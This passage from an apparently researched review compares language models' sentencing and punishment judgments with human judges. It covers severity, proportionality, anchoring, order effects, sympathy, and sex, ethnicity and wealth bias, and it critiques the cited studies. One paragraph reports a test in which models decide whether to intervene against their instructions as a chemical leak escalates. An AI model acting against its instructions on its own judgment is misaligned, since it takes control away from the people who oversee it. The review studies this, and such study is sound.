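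To show the required format, the JudiFair prompt also included a sample answer of 180 months for intentional homicide. That number could have anchored the models' answers in other cases. An anchor that high would raise short prison sentences the most, and overshooting a short sentence produces a large percentage error. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test by running the same cases with a sample answer of six months.

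Worked examples could have the opposite effect. A model may rank crimes correctly but lack information about how many months a particular country gives for them, which a few local cases with their sentences would supply. Some prompts in the retired judges study included examples, but the JudiFair prompt did not. It is uncertain how much examples help. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran six experiments with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that precedents had little effect on the models' responses. But their experiments concerned conflicts between legal rules and justice, so precedents might matter more when choosing the length of a sentence.

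Katz and Zamir also found that models told to follow the law largely ignored considerations of justice, while human participants balanced the two. Asking the models to predict what judges would decide, rather than decide themselves, made them somewhat less rigid. This could affect severity where judges soften the penalties the law suggests. The JudiFair models had to act as judges and apply Chinese law, and they might have been more lenient if asked to predict the court's sentence instead.

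Letting models reason before they answer also seems to help, at least in smaller models. Chen and colleagues tested models on Chinese cases. They divided prison terms into ten bands, from six months or less to more than ten years, and counted how often a model's sentence fell in the same band as the court's. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, it chose the right band in 11% of cases in one dataset and 15% in another, compared with the 10% expected from picking a band at random. Asking it to reason first raised these figures to 21% and 23%. Giving it access to statutes, precedents and sentencing guidelines raised the second figure further, to 29%. The JudiFair models had to answer without explanation, which may have worsened their errors.

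Larger models also did better. With no reasoning step, Qwen3-235B chose the right band 37% to 38% of the time, about three times as often as Qwen3-8B. A wrong band may be too high or too low, so these figures don't show whether larger models are harsher or more lenient. In JudiFair, DeepSeek V3 was still off by 49 months and 131% on average, though it was by far the largest of the models with a known size. Hu and colleagues ran it only at temperature 1.

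Models can also differ from one another as much as they differ from judges. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation Ethics of LLMs in Legal Domain*, gave eight models a few Chinese cases and varied the defendant's occupation. Averaged over the occupations, the sentences ranged from about 67 months for ChatGLM2 to about 110 months for Baichuan2-Chat, with GPT-4 at 76. Hu and colleagues criticise the study for relying on only 11 judgments, so the exact figures are unreliable. But a gap of more than three years between models is a reason to measure each model's severity separately. The model versions named in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so a court could not assume that a newer model would be similarly harsh or lenient.

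## Do models punish serious wrongs more than minor ones?

A model's average severity does not show whether it punishes serious wrongs more than minor ones. The experiments that measured this directly used models released by mid-2025. They suggest that those models distinguished wrongdoing from innocent conduct more reliably than serious wrongs from minor ones. Some 2026 models rank wrongs well by seriousness, but the evidence comes from ratings, not penalties.

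### A game with a single penalty

The largest experiment, reported in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), compared 4,068 simulated players with 1,159 adults in a game from behavioural economics. Two people earn 30 points together, and one of them decides how to divide the points. An observer with no stake in the division receives 10 points and may spend some of them to punish the divider. Punishment removes all of the divider's earnings but doesn't change the other person's share.

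The splits ran from 15:15 to 20:10 in steps of one point, and punishing took 0 to 9 of the player's own points. In the main study, every player faced all 60 combinations. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each simulated 1,017 players, and each player's persona copied the age, gender and psychological test scores of a real participant.

People punished more often as the split became less fair. The models' punishment rate jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed high and roughly level through 20:10. A divider who kept one point more than a fair share was therefore about as likely to lose everything as one who kept five more.

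The models also punished more often overall than people did. Liu and colleagues report odds ratios, which are the odds that a model punishes divided by the odds that a person does. The ratio was 11.7 for o3-mini, 34.8 for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished half the time, these models would punish 92%, 97% and 98% of the time. The printed figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 8.4, but this is probably a misprint, because the coefficient beside it (18.33) implies an odds ratio of about 90 million, which would mean the model punished almost every time.

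Raising the price of punishing generally had a weaker effect on the models than on people. Among people, the odds of punishing fell by 55% for each increase of about 2.9 points in the price (an odds ratio of 0.45), whereas GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose. This is not much of a fault in a judge, who doesn't have to pay to pass a longer sentence. The human players also had real money at stake, although a point was worth only 0.01 yuan, and the models had none.

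### What the game cannot show

The game has only one penalty, so it measures how often models punish, not how severely. A player who thinks a 20:10 split is five times as bad as a 16:14 split cannot choose a penalty five times as large, and can only set a cut-off and punish every split beyond it. The punishment rate may also level off after 16:14 because a model that already punishes nearly every 16:14 split has little room to punish 20:10 splits more often.

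The position of the cut-off is more informative. Punishment takes 16 points from a divider who kept one too many (a 16:14 split) and 20 points from one who kept five too many (a 20:10 split). The only alternative was to let the divider off, but losing everything is hard to defend as a response to one extra point. The game is therefore good evidence that these models were too harsh on slight unfairness, but much weaker evidence that they would fail to grade their penalties if they had a range to choose from.

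The human curve could be smooth even if individual people didn't grade their responses. Suppose five people each follow a rigid rule. The first punishes every split from 16:14 upwards, the second every split from 17:13, and so on up to the fifth, who punishes only 20:10. As a group, they would punish 20% of the time at 16:14, rising in even steps to 100% at 20:10. The human average may be gradual partly because people draw the line in different places, whereas one model playing 1,017 personas tends to draw it in the same place.

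The range of wrongs is also narrow. Even the least fair split left the other person a third of the points, so the wrongs in the game differ much less in seriousness than a shove and a stabbing do.

### Asking for emotions

After seeing each split, and again after deciding, players rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were on scales from −100 to 100. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues found that asking for these ratings roughly doubled the odds of punishment. The increase was about the same in o3-mini as in people, and larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. People who solved arithmetic problems instead of rating their feelings did not punish more, so the interruption alone does not explain the effect in people.

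The reports also raised punishment for slight unfairness, which narrows the gap between the punishments for slight and worse wrongs. Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion guides the models' choices. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written down a strongly negative rating then makes a decision that matches it. Either way, a court or employer that asked a model for its reaction to a case before asking for a penalty could get a harsher answer.

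*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a related effect in cases closer to law, including drunk driving and medical errors. Researchers steered models towards anger and measured how strongly they agreed that "recommended punishment should be severe". Anger tended to increase agreement when the models reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. The scores are averaged over all the cases, so they show a change in the overall level of punishment but not whether the difference between punishments for serious and minor wrongs changed.

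### Theft by value

Prison terms vary in length, so a sentencing experiment can directly measure how much punishment rises with the seriousness of the wrong. In *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) gave Llama 2 and Mixtral Polish-language case files about a shop theft. They varied the price of the stolen item from 1,000 to 10,000 zloty, the defendant's sex, and the defendant's number of children from none to five. The defendant always had a clean record, and the shop always got the item back undamaged. Polish law allowed prison terms of three months to five years.

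Neither model gave men and women significantly different sentences. Llama 2 averaged 5.67 months for men and 5.53 for women, and Mixtral averaged 7.51 and 6.78. The researchers discarded malformed answers, including a fragment of computer code that gave women 6 months and everyone else 8.

The paper doesn't establish whether Llama 2 gave longer sentences for stealing more expensive items. It reports exactly the same averages, correlation (0.159) and p-values for the effect of the item's value as for the effect of the number of children, so one set of figures is almost certainly a copy of the other. If the figures do belong to the item's value, the average sentence rose 12%, from 5.28 to 5.90 months, when the item was worth ten times as much, while the median stayed at 6 months.

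Mixtral's sentences showed no significant relationship with value, but this result has a problem too. The reported test statistic and p-value fit a comparison of six groups, which is the number of family sizes, rather than ten prices. The researchers may have merged some prices or analysed the wrong variable.

Even with clean figures, it would be hard to judge how much sentences should rise with the value of the stolen item. The paper's abstract treats value as legally irrelevant to the sentence, while its conclusion calls it relevant. On von Hirsch's account, stealing a more expensive item is more serious because it does or risks more harm. Here the shop lost nothing in the end, so only the harm risked differed between cases, and a small increase in sentence might be right. A fairer test would include thefts in which the victim never recovered the item.

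### Penalties on a scale

A game with graded penalties avoids the main weakness of the all-or-nothing design. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, put copies of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, into groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot that benefited the whole group. In one version, players could then give each of the others 0 to 10 punishment points. Each point took one token from the punisher and three from the target. Players who hold tokens back profit from everyone else's contributions, so proportionate punishment would be heaviest for those who gave least.

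Only the largest of the six models, with 32 billion parameters, clearly punished players more when they contributed less. Its punishment rose by 0.25 for each token a player held back. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave the most punishment to the players who contributed most, and the other two showed almost no relationship between contribution and punishment. These results don't establish that larger models grade penalties better. Teo calls them unstable because they changed with model size and with the wording of the penalty. The software also recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment.

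In the 2023 punishment game, Chan and colleagues found that among GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions, larger ones were more likely to choose the proportionate punishment over the harsh and lenient ones. The choices of UnifiedQA and the GPT-3 models without that training changed little with size. But in open conversation, text-davinci-003, one of the instruction-trained models, recommended the lenient punishment in seven of nine dialogues (three dialogues for each of three scenarios).

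These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the test had two weaknesses that a successor should avoid. When Chan and colleagues rechecked a sample of scenarios written by GPT-3 and assessed by paid reviewers, they found a false positive rate of 30%. Half of the reviewers' errors came from wrongly accepting a punishment as lenient. The game also never varied how serious a given wrong was, so a model that always picked the most moderate-sounding option would score well without adjusting punishments to the seriousness of the wrong.

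### Motives and blame

The seriousness of a wrong depends on blame as well as harm, so a model that judged harm perfectly could still misjudge the wrong if it misread the person's motives. Two papers from late 2026 find that models attribute kinder motives to others than people do. Both use a story about a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. Bauer either stays silent or reports the fraud to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper.

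Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate Bauer's motives on a six-point scale. On average, the models rated the wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did and the wish to harm the colleague 1.07 points lower. They ranked Bauer's moral character much as people did, but in four of the five models, hostile motives were less strongly associated with poor character ratings than they were among people.

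The pattern persists in newer models. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found it in Gemma 4 and in four Claude models tested in October 2026, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Bauer reported the fraud, all of them attributed to Bauer more concern for others and less hostility than people did.

This tendency could lead a model to choose too light a penalty when it misses the spite behind an injury. The effect would probably be greatest in the gravest cases, where malice contributes most to seriousness, so penalties would rise less steeply with the seriousness of the wrong.

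Neither paper measured sanctions, though, so these findings are only weak evidence about sentencing. The models rated the whistleblower but not the colleague who committed the fraud, so they may just be generous to people who do something admirable. When Bauer stayed silent, Gemma 4 rated the physician's sense of duty and concern for others lower than people did, which suggests that it is not generous in every case.

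Case files also tend to contain evidence of motive, and Gemma 4 responded strongly to such evidence. Wu and Shi asked it to complete a sentence explaining why an employee in a similar insurance story had acted as he did. It named a hostile motive in at most 1% of its answers, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% for people. Its rate rose to between 55% and 93% after the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge. A judge should not assume malice without evidence, so the model's default might be better than people's in a courtroom.

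If the bias carried over to sanctions, adjusting the model's answers might not remove it. Wu and Shi compared Gemma 4's ratings with its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The signal for hostile motives was weak in the activations too, so the model was not detecting malice and then omitting it from the rating.

### Ratings from newer models

Tests of 2026 models show more about how they rate wrongs than about how they punish them. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate thousands of social media comments for hatefulness. The questions ranged from disrespect and insult to calls for violence and genocide. The resulting ranking of comments closely matched the one derived from human ratings, with a correlation of 0.916, so at least for hate speech, these models have much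 of the judgment needed to punish more serious wrongs more severely.

The models were less reliable at the severe end. They needed much stronger evidence than people did before they rated a comment as dehumanising, violent or genocidal. On those three questions, the answer options also didn't work as successive steps, so "strongly agree" did not consistently mark a worse comment than "agree". A moderator that tied a longer suspension to each step would therefore not consistently give worse comments longer suspensions.

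Other work finds that models avoid the ends of a scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared model and human marks for essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the models marked the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it, so the gap between the two groups was 278 points smaller than in the human marks. Random error in the human marks can produce some of this shrinkage. The paper checked for that but labels the finding exploratory. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-5's scoring of a clinical drawing test, where low scores came out too high and high scores too low.

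If models also bunched their sentences in the middle of the scale, the range of penalties would shrink, as with Model Y in the worked example. This would also fit the Chinese comparison, where models overshot some sentences, if those were the short ones. But models don't always bunch in the middle. In Wu and Dreher's study, they gave the top mark to all three statements about duty in 45% to 71% of responses. Testers therefore have to check how a model uses the particular scale of penalties, rather than assume that essay marks predict prison terms.

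The seriousness of a wrong may also affect models' responses more for some groups than for others. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) varied misconduct over three levels of severity and found that most models criticised men in more punitive language than women, though the gap tended to shrink as the misconduct got worse. If the criticism grew harsher with severity, as one would expect, it must have grown faster for women.

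No test has yet measured how the penalties current models recommend change as a single wrong becomes steadily worse. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes assaults, frauds and burglaries at four levels of severity, from minor to critical, but uses yes-or-no questions. A tester could reuse these scenarios and ask models for a sentence in months.

Such a test would need several wordings of each case. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran nine frontier models through three workplace dilemmas, each with five levels of rising stakes and five paraphrases of every level. In one dilemma, a chemical leak grew from a contained breach to one that threatened a nearby school, and the model had to decide whether to intervene against its instructions. A coherent model would keep the same decision as the stakes rose, or switch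 only once. No model behaved coherently across all three dilemmas, and paraphrasing alone changed how often a model acted by as much as 99 percentage points at a single level. A slope measured from one wording of each case could therefore reflect the phrasing more than the seriousness of the wrong.

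## Do irrelevant details and wording change the sanction?

A good test includes both changes to the case description that should affect the sanction and changes that should not. Remorse and a prior record normally count in sentencing, so they should affect the model's recommendation. A roll of the dice or the order in which the penalties are listed should make no difference.

The relevance of other details is disputed. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant may include facts that reduce blame, such as threats the defendant acted under, or it may only make the defendant likeable. On von Hirsch's account, only the threats should lower the sanction, but the same portrait often describes threats and makes the defendant likeable.

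### Irrelevant numbers

Anchoring is easiest to recognise when the number is irrelevant to the case. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had legal professionals throw dice before sentencing a shoplifter. The mean sentence was 5.28 months when the dice showed 3 and 7.81 months when they showed 9. The difference of 2.53 months is 42% of the 6-point difference between the rolls.

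In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tried an adapted version on Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Every prompt contained the same shoplifting case, preceded by one sentence giving the sum of two dice. They collected 500 responses for each sum from 2 to 12. The average sentence was 6.248 months when the sum was 3 and 6.550 months when it was 9. The difference of 0.302 months, or about nine days, is only 5% of the six-point increase in the anchor.

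The figures for Jev and the lawyers measure different things, although Jev looks far more resistant. Jev assigned probabilities to sentences on a scale from 3 to 9 months instead of naming one, and the researchers calculated the weighted average. If it had given 6 months a probability of 70% and 9 months a probability of 30%, the implied sentence would have been 6.9 months. The scale's endpoints limited how far an anchor could move the average, and a model with no preference would average 6 months.

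Jev barely favored any term over the others. Its average confidence peaked at 17.6% and fell to 0.8% when the dice sum was 12, which means its probabilities were then spread almost evenly across the terms. The dice total was also only a passing remark in Jev's case, whereas the lawyers in the original experiment had to treat it as a prosecutor's demand.

The evidence that the dice had some effect is much stronger than the evidence about its size. However, the implied sentence fell as the sum of the dice went from 2 to 4 and generally rose from 5 onwards. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in sentence between sums of 3 and 9 is narrow (0.287 to 0.318 months), but it comes from repeating a single case, so we can't use it to predict what would happen with a burglary.

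### A prosecutor's demand

In many countries, prosecutors regularly ask the court for a particular sentence. In experiments, trial judges moved their sentences towards the prosecutor's demand, however relevant they considered it. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on language models.

Results from general questions suggest that a demand would affect a model more than dice do. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested two kinds of anchor on 11 models. For the first, they suggested a value, asking for instance whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for the model's own estimate. For the second, they mentioned an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114, just before asking how much a pelican weighs.

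Suggested values anchored GPT-4o on 36.7% of questions, while irrelevant numbers did so on 12.8%. For Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model, the figures were 33.3% and 5%. These percentages are not strictly comparable because the researchers used a different cut-off for each kind of anchor. The two smallest models also showed the opposite pattern. Still, a demand for 36 months is much more like a suggested value than like a slot machine, so Jev's nine days may be a poor guide to the effect a prosecutor could have.

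Hints like these have affected several generations of models. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose answers moved in the same direction as the hint in 151 of 162 comparisons. Huang and colleagues found that the two reasoning models they tested were the least affected, but suggested values still anchored both on about a third of questions.

A prosecutor's demand can be relevant, because the prosecutor may know what sentence local courts usually give for the offence. A model that moves towards the demand might be using that information sensibly rather than anchoring. A tester could distinguish the two by stating in the prompt that the demand came from a random number generator. If the model's sentence still followed the demand, the model would be anchoring.

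### Seeing an earlier decision

Anyone who reviews a sanction normally sees the original one first, and that could act as an anchor too. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied this by having eight models score 20 pieces of writing and computer code from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also labelled the unchanged text a revision and gave it a prior score, which the researchers had picked at random from values below the pass mark of 4.

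Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the prior score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

In the models that the researchers examined more closely, having a prior score mattered much more than whether it was high or low within the tested range. This may not be ordinary anchoring, because the models may have treated any failing score as a sign that an earlier reviewer had found something wrong. Every prior score was a fail, so the experiment can't show whether a generous one would have raised the ratings.

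A second experiment used a company's classification data, with correct labels supplied by humans. Showing the model a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgements towards the wrong answer. This setup is closer to an appeal, where the reviewer has to notice if the first decision was wrong.

Neither experiment involved sanctions, but a model that sees a 30-day suspension before reviewing the case would probably settle on it more often than one that decides without seeing it. Neither warning the model to disregard the earlier score nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the shift in ratings, although the warning did improve accuracy on the company's data. A more dependable approach is to have the model choose a sanction before it sees the original and then compare the two. That would work even where the reviewer is supposed to uphold any sanction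 within a reasonable range, since the comparison can come last.

### The order of options and evidence

A moderator's list of penalties usually starts with either a warning or a permanent ban, and Jev's answers on another task suggest that this order could affect which penalty it recommends. In that task, Jev chose between a programme that eliminated one risk completely and one that prevented more harm overall. When only the order of the options changed, Jev picked the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when it came second, but in only 65.6% when it came first.

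The order of the evidence can matter too. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases and asked them to rate how likely the defendant was to be guilty, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). Each case presented an incriminating part and an exonerating part, in either order. In half of the conditions, the model also rated guilt after the first part. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

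| | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, interim rating first | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, interim rating first | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| Humans, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| Humans, interim rating first | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Whatever came last had more influence on both the models and people. GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive to order than GPT-4o and less sensitive than the humans. The interim rating raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, much as asking players about their emotions increased punishment in the fairness game. A platform could produce a similar effect if it has a model score a post for severity and later decide the case in the same conversation.

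Three alternative prompts did little to help. One cast the model as a legal expert, another told it to take its time, and a third told it to be ready to justify its rating. Telling GPT-4o to take its time reduced the order effect by 0.32 points but did not remove it.

These are ratings of guilt, and a model might handle the facts that bear on punishment differently. An equivalent test for sentencing would present the aggravating facts before the mitigating ones, then reverse the order and check whether the recommended sentence changed.

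### Sympathy

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes prosecution. Its four versions combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower-court decision that was or was not consistent with precedent.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved the same way, but judges were swayed by sympathy and did not follow precedent. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned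 the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

One reading is that GPT-4o was more impartial than the judges. Two defendants who did the same thing under the same law should get the same result on appeal, however likeable either of them is.

GPT-4o may instead have been too rigid. Students may follow a rule more closely than experienced judges do because they haven't yet learned to recognise when it would produce an injustice. Posner takes this possibility seriously. He asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" in an April 2026 lecture, which the law school describes in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

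The experiment can't show which reading holds for sanctions, because GPT-4o decided an appeal rather than a sentence. Precedent is central to an appeal, and the defendant's character has little bearing on whether the lower court applied the law correctly. Personal circumstances matter much more in sentencing, and a model that ignored all of them would miss facts that affect blame.

Later work has similar findings but the same limitation. Posner's lecture also covered an experiment on choice of law, which means deciding which jurisdiction's rules apply. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, whereas the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Katz and Zamir had slightly more success than Posner and Saran in using prompts to make models less formalistic. Telling the models to consider sympathy for the parties helped somewhat, but they remained far more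 rigid than people.

The instruction had a much larger effect. When Katz and Zamir told the models to decide on the basis of justice, the models disregarded the legal rules. A court that uses a model to recommend sentences could therefore get very different recommendations depending on whether its prompt mentions law or justice, and the defendant would probably never see that prompt.

### Statements by the defendant

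A defendant's statement can combine remorse, an excuse and an emotional appeal. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models act as jurors in 500 invented US criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and statements, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. The models chose a verdict from a list of charges, which an expert had graded from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious crime).

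The defendant's statement made no difference in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. Fifteen of the 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave harsher verdicts on average with the statement than without it. The average changes were small, ranging from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3.

It would be wrong to conclude that these models punish remorse, because a defendant's apology can also be an admission. In one of the cases, a woman on trial for stabbing her partner tells the jury that she is sorry, that she feared for her life, and that she reacted when he came at her with a bottle. Her statement also tells the jury that she stabbed him, which is a legitimate reason to convict, and a juror who hears it could reasonably choose a more serious verdict.

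Courts also consider remorse mainly at sentencing, after they have established what the defendant did. A fairer test would keep the verdict fixed, add an apology with no new facts, and ask the model for a sentence. The apology should reduce the sentence or leave it unchanged.

### Status and the portrayal of victims

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) looked at prestige, which is closer to a purely irrelevant detail. The study was small: it covered five models, used one short scenario for each comparison, and aimed for ten valid answers per prompt.

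In one scenario, either a doctor or a receptionist had stolen from patients. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor 3.14 years on average and the receptionist 2.08, a gap of almost 13 months. ChatGPT 5 Instant gave the doctor about two months more than the receptionist, while ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the doctor slightly less. Claude Sonnet 4 produced no valid answer in up to 30 attempts. In the human research that Liu used as a benchmark, the more prestigious defendant received about eight months more.

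Ten runs are too few to measure a difference of this size reliably. Suppose a model's sentences for the same case have a standard deviation of about 12 months. The difference between two averages of ten runs would then have a standard error of more than five months, so the test could easily miss a real eight-month gap or show a similar one by chance. Occupation may also be relevant here, because a doctor who steals from patients arguably abuses a greater trust, which would make the theft more serious.

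Company prestige had a larger and more uniform effect. All five models awarded more compensation when the employer in a discrimination case was a prestigious firm, from 1.6 times as much for ChatGPT 5 Thinking to 3 times as much for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ratio in the human benchmark was also 3. Compensation is supposed to match the employee's loss. A firm's reputation doesn't obviously change that loss, although a better-paid job would increase it.

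The study's findings on victims are less relevant to sanctions. Liu asked the models to rate a person's moral character with and without a wrong done to that person. When a classmate broke a student's iPad, the student's rating rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 points among people. A model that rates victims more highly might also recommend heavier punishments for offenders, but Liu did not ask the models how the classmate should be punished.

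### Running the same case again

Language models write by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and then picking one. The temperature setting controls how they pick. At temperature 1, the model picks each option with the probability it assigned. Lower temperatures favour the most likely option more strongly, and at temperature 0 the model always picks it. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power of 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 100%.

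Suppose a model gives 24 months a probability of 60% and 36 months a probability of 40%. At temperature 1, four defendants in ten would get the extra year. At 0.5, about three in ten would, and at 0, none would. The model's underlying probabilities are the same in all three cases, but at temperature 0 the answers don't show how close they were. Temperature 0 can also increase the effect of an irrelevant detail. If a stray number shifted the probabilities of 24 and 36 months from 51–49 to 49–51, every sentence would change from 24 months to 36 at temperature 0, but only about one in fifty would change at temperature 1.

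Lowering the temperature does not remove systematic bias either. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested four temperatures from 0 to 2, and earlier scores had much the same effect at each. When Bessis and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.2, the average ratings for each case and condition hardly changed. The averages at the two temperatures had a correlation of 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2.

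Studies disagree about how much models vary between runs. *Comparing AI and Human judges* reports consistency, and Katz and Zamir similarly found far less variation in models than in people. But Hu and colleagues found inconsistency throughout their Chinese cases, and in Liu's discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. An open-ended sum gives a model far more room to vary than a prison term within legal limits, which may explain part of the disagreement.

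Comparisons with people are also biased in the models' favor. The 123 retired judges in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* were different decision-makers, while repeated runs of one model are more like asking the same judge again. A defendant may still prefer the model, since the sentence would depend less on who happened to hear the case. But an unusually harsh model could affect defendants across the country, rather than only those in one judge's courtroom.

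A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a well-known puzzle that asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The job alone must be at least as likely, because everyone who fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. Jev answered the original puzzle correctly in all 500 responses, but it got a reworded version wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. A court that ran each case ten times and trusted unanimous answers would not catch this kind of error.

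## Do sanctions depend on the offender's race, sex or other group?

A model that gives the same answer on every run can still give one group longer sentences than another. In the largest sentencing test, models released in 2024 and early 2025 often changed a prison term when researchers changed only the defendant's sex, ethnicity or wealth. Most changes were small, and they did not consistently disadvantage the groups one might expect. Audits of newer models in hiring, lending and medicine found almost no effect of race, but those tasks differ from punishment.

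### Changing one fact in Chinese cases

Hu and colleagues built JudiFair by taking 1,100 Chinese judgments and changing one fact at a time. They varied 65 characteristics, such as the defendant's ethnicity and the judge's age, which produced 177,100 versions. They left out crimes for which the law makes a characteristic relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case. They gave the model each version in a separate query.

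The simplest measure is how often the model's answer changed when the fact changed. Hu and colleagues put the average at over 15% of judgments in one sentence and around 18% in the next, but their results table gives 20.6% at temperature 0. Two erratic models, DeepSeek R1-32B (55%) and LFM 40B (59%), raise that figure, and the other 13 average 15.0%.

A model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, so none of these figures is a rate of bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test of medical decisions in which six models gave different answers in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated pairs. Some of the changes in JudiFair were probably random too.

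Hu and colleagues therefore also checked whether sentences changed consistently in one direction. They compared versions of the same judgment and estimated how much each characteristic lengthened or shortened the sentence on average. They made 96 comparisons per model and counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 10 significant results per model. Fourteen of the 15 models had between 19 and 39. LFM 40B had 12, but its answers were also the most erratic, which makes a consistent bias harder to detect.

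### Which defendants received longer sentences

Hu and colleagues' detailed tables don't support their claims that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts and that models generally treat women more leniently when sex has a significant effect. The table below converts the significant results for two characteristics into approximate percentages.

| Model | Women compared with men | Ethnic minorities compared with Han Chinese |
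|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | +11% | −12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +11% | −10% |
| Mistral NeMo | +8% | −13% |
| DeepSeek R1-32B | +7% | −13% |
| GLM 4 Flash | +6% | −9% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | +4% | −6% |
| GLM 4 | −3% | +2% |
| Phi 4 | −3% | not significant |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −4% | not significant |
| LFM 7B | not significant | +4% |

Six models gave women longer sentences and three gave them shorter ones. The published tables are incomplete, so the full counts could be higher. The increases were also larger than the decreases.

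The same six models were harsher on women and more lenient towards ethnic minorities. They come from five developers, so a coincidence seems unlikely. The models may have learned from similar text, or the wording of the cases with female or minority defendants may have affected them in the same way. Hu and colleagues could test whether the wording matters by describing each defendant's sex and ethnicity in several ways.

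Hu and colleagues' tables also don't support their claim that rural registration tends to increase the models' sentences, a pattern earlier research found in human judges. China's household registration system, hukou, records where a person officially lives and has traditionally separated rural from urban residents, but the tables compare local defendants with non-local ones, not rural with urban. Non-local defendants received longer sentences from two models and shorter ones from two others, and every difference was about 1% or 2%.

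Wealth had a more consistent effect. Most models with a significant result gave a penniless defendant a shorter sentence than one with a million in savings, typically by 5% to 12%. The largest effect came from the judge's wealth, which has no bearing on what the defendant deserves. LFM 7B's sentences were about 40% shorter when the case file described the judge as penniless.

A statistically significant difference can be small, so a count of significant results doesn't show how large the differences are. GLM 4's sentences for non-local defendants were 1% longer, and the result was significant because the same small shift appeared across many cases. On a three-year sentence, 1% is about 11 days. Gemini Flash 1.5's sentences for women were 11% longer, which would add about four months to the same sentence.

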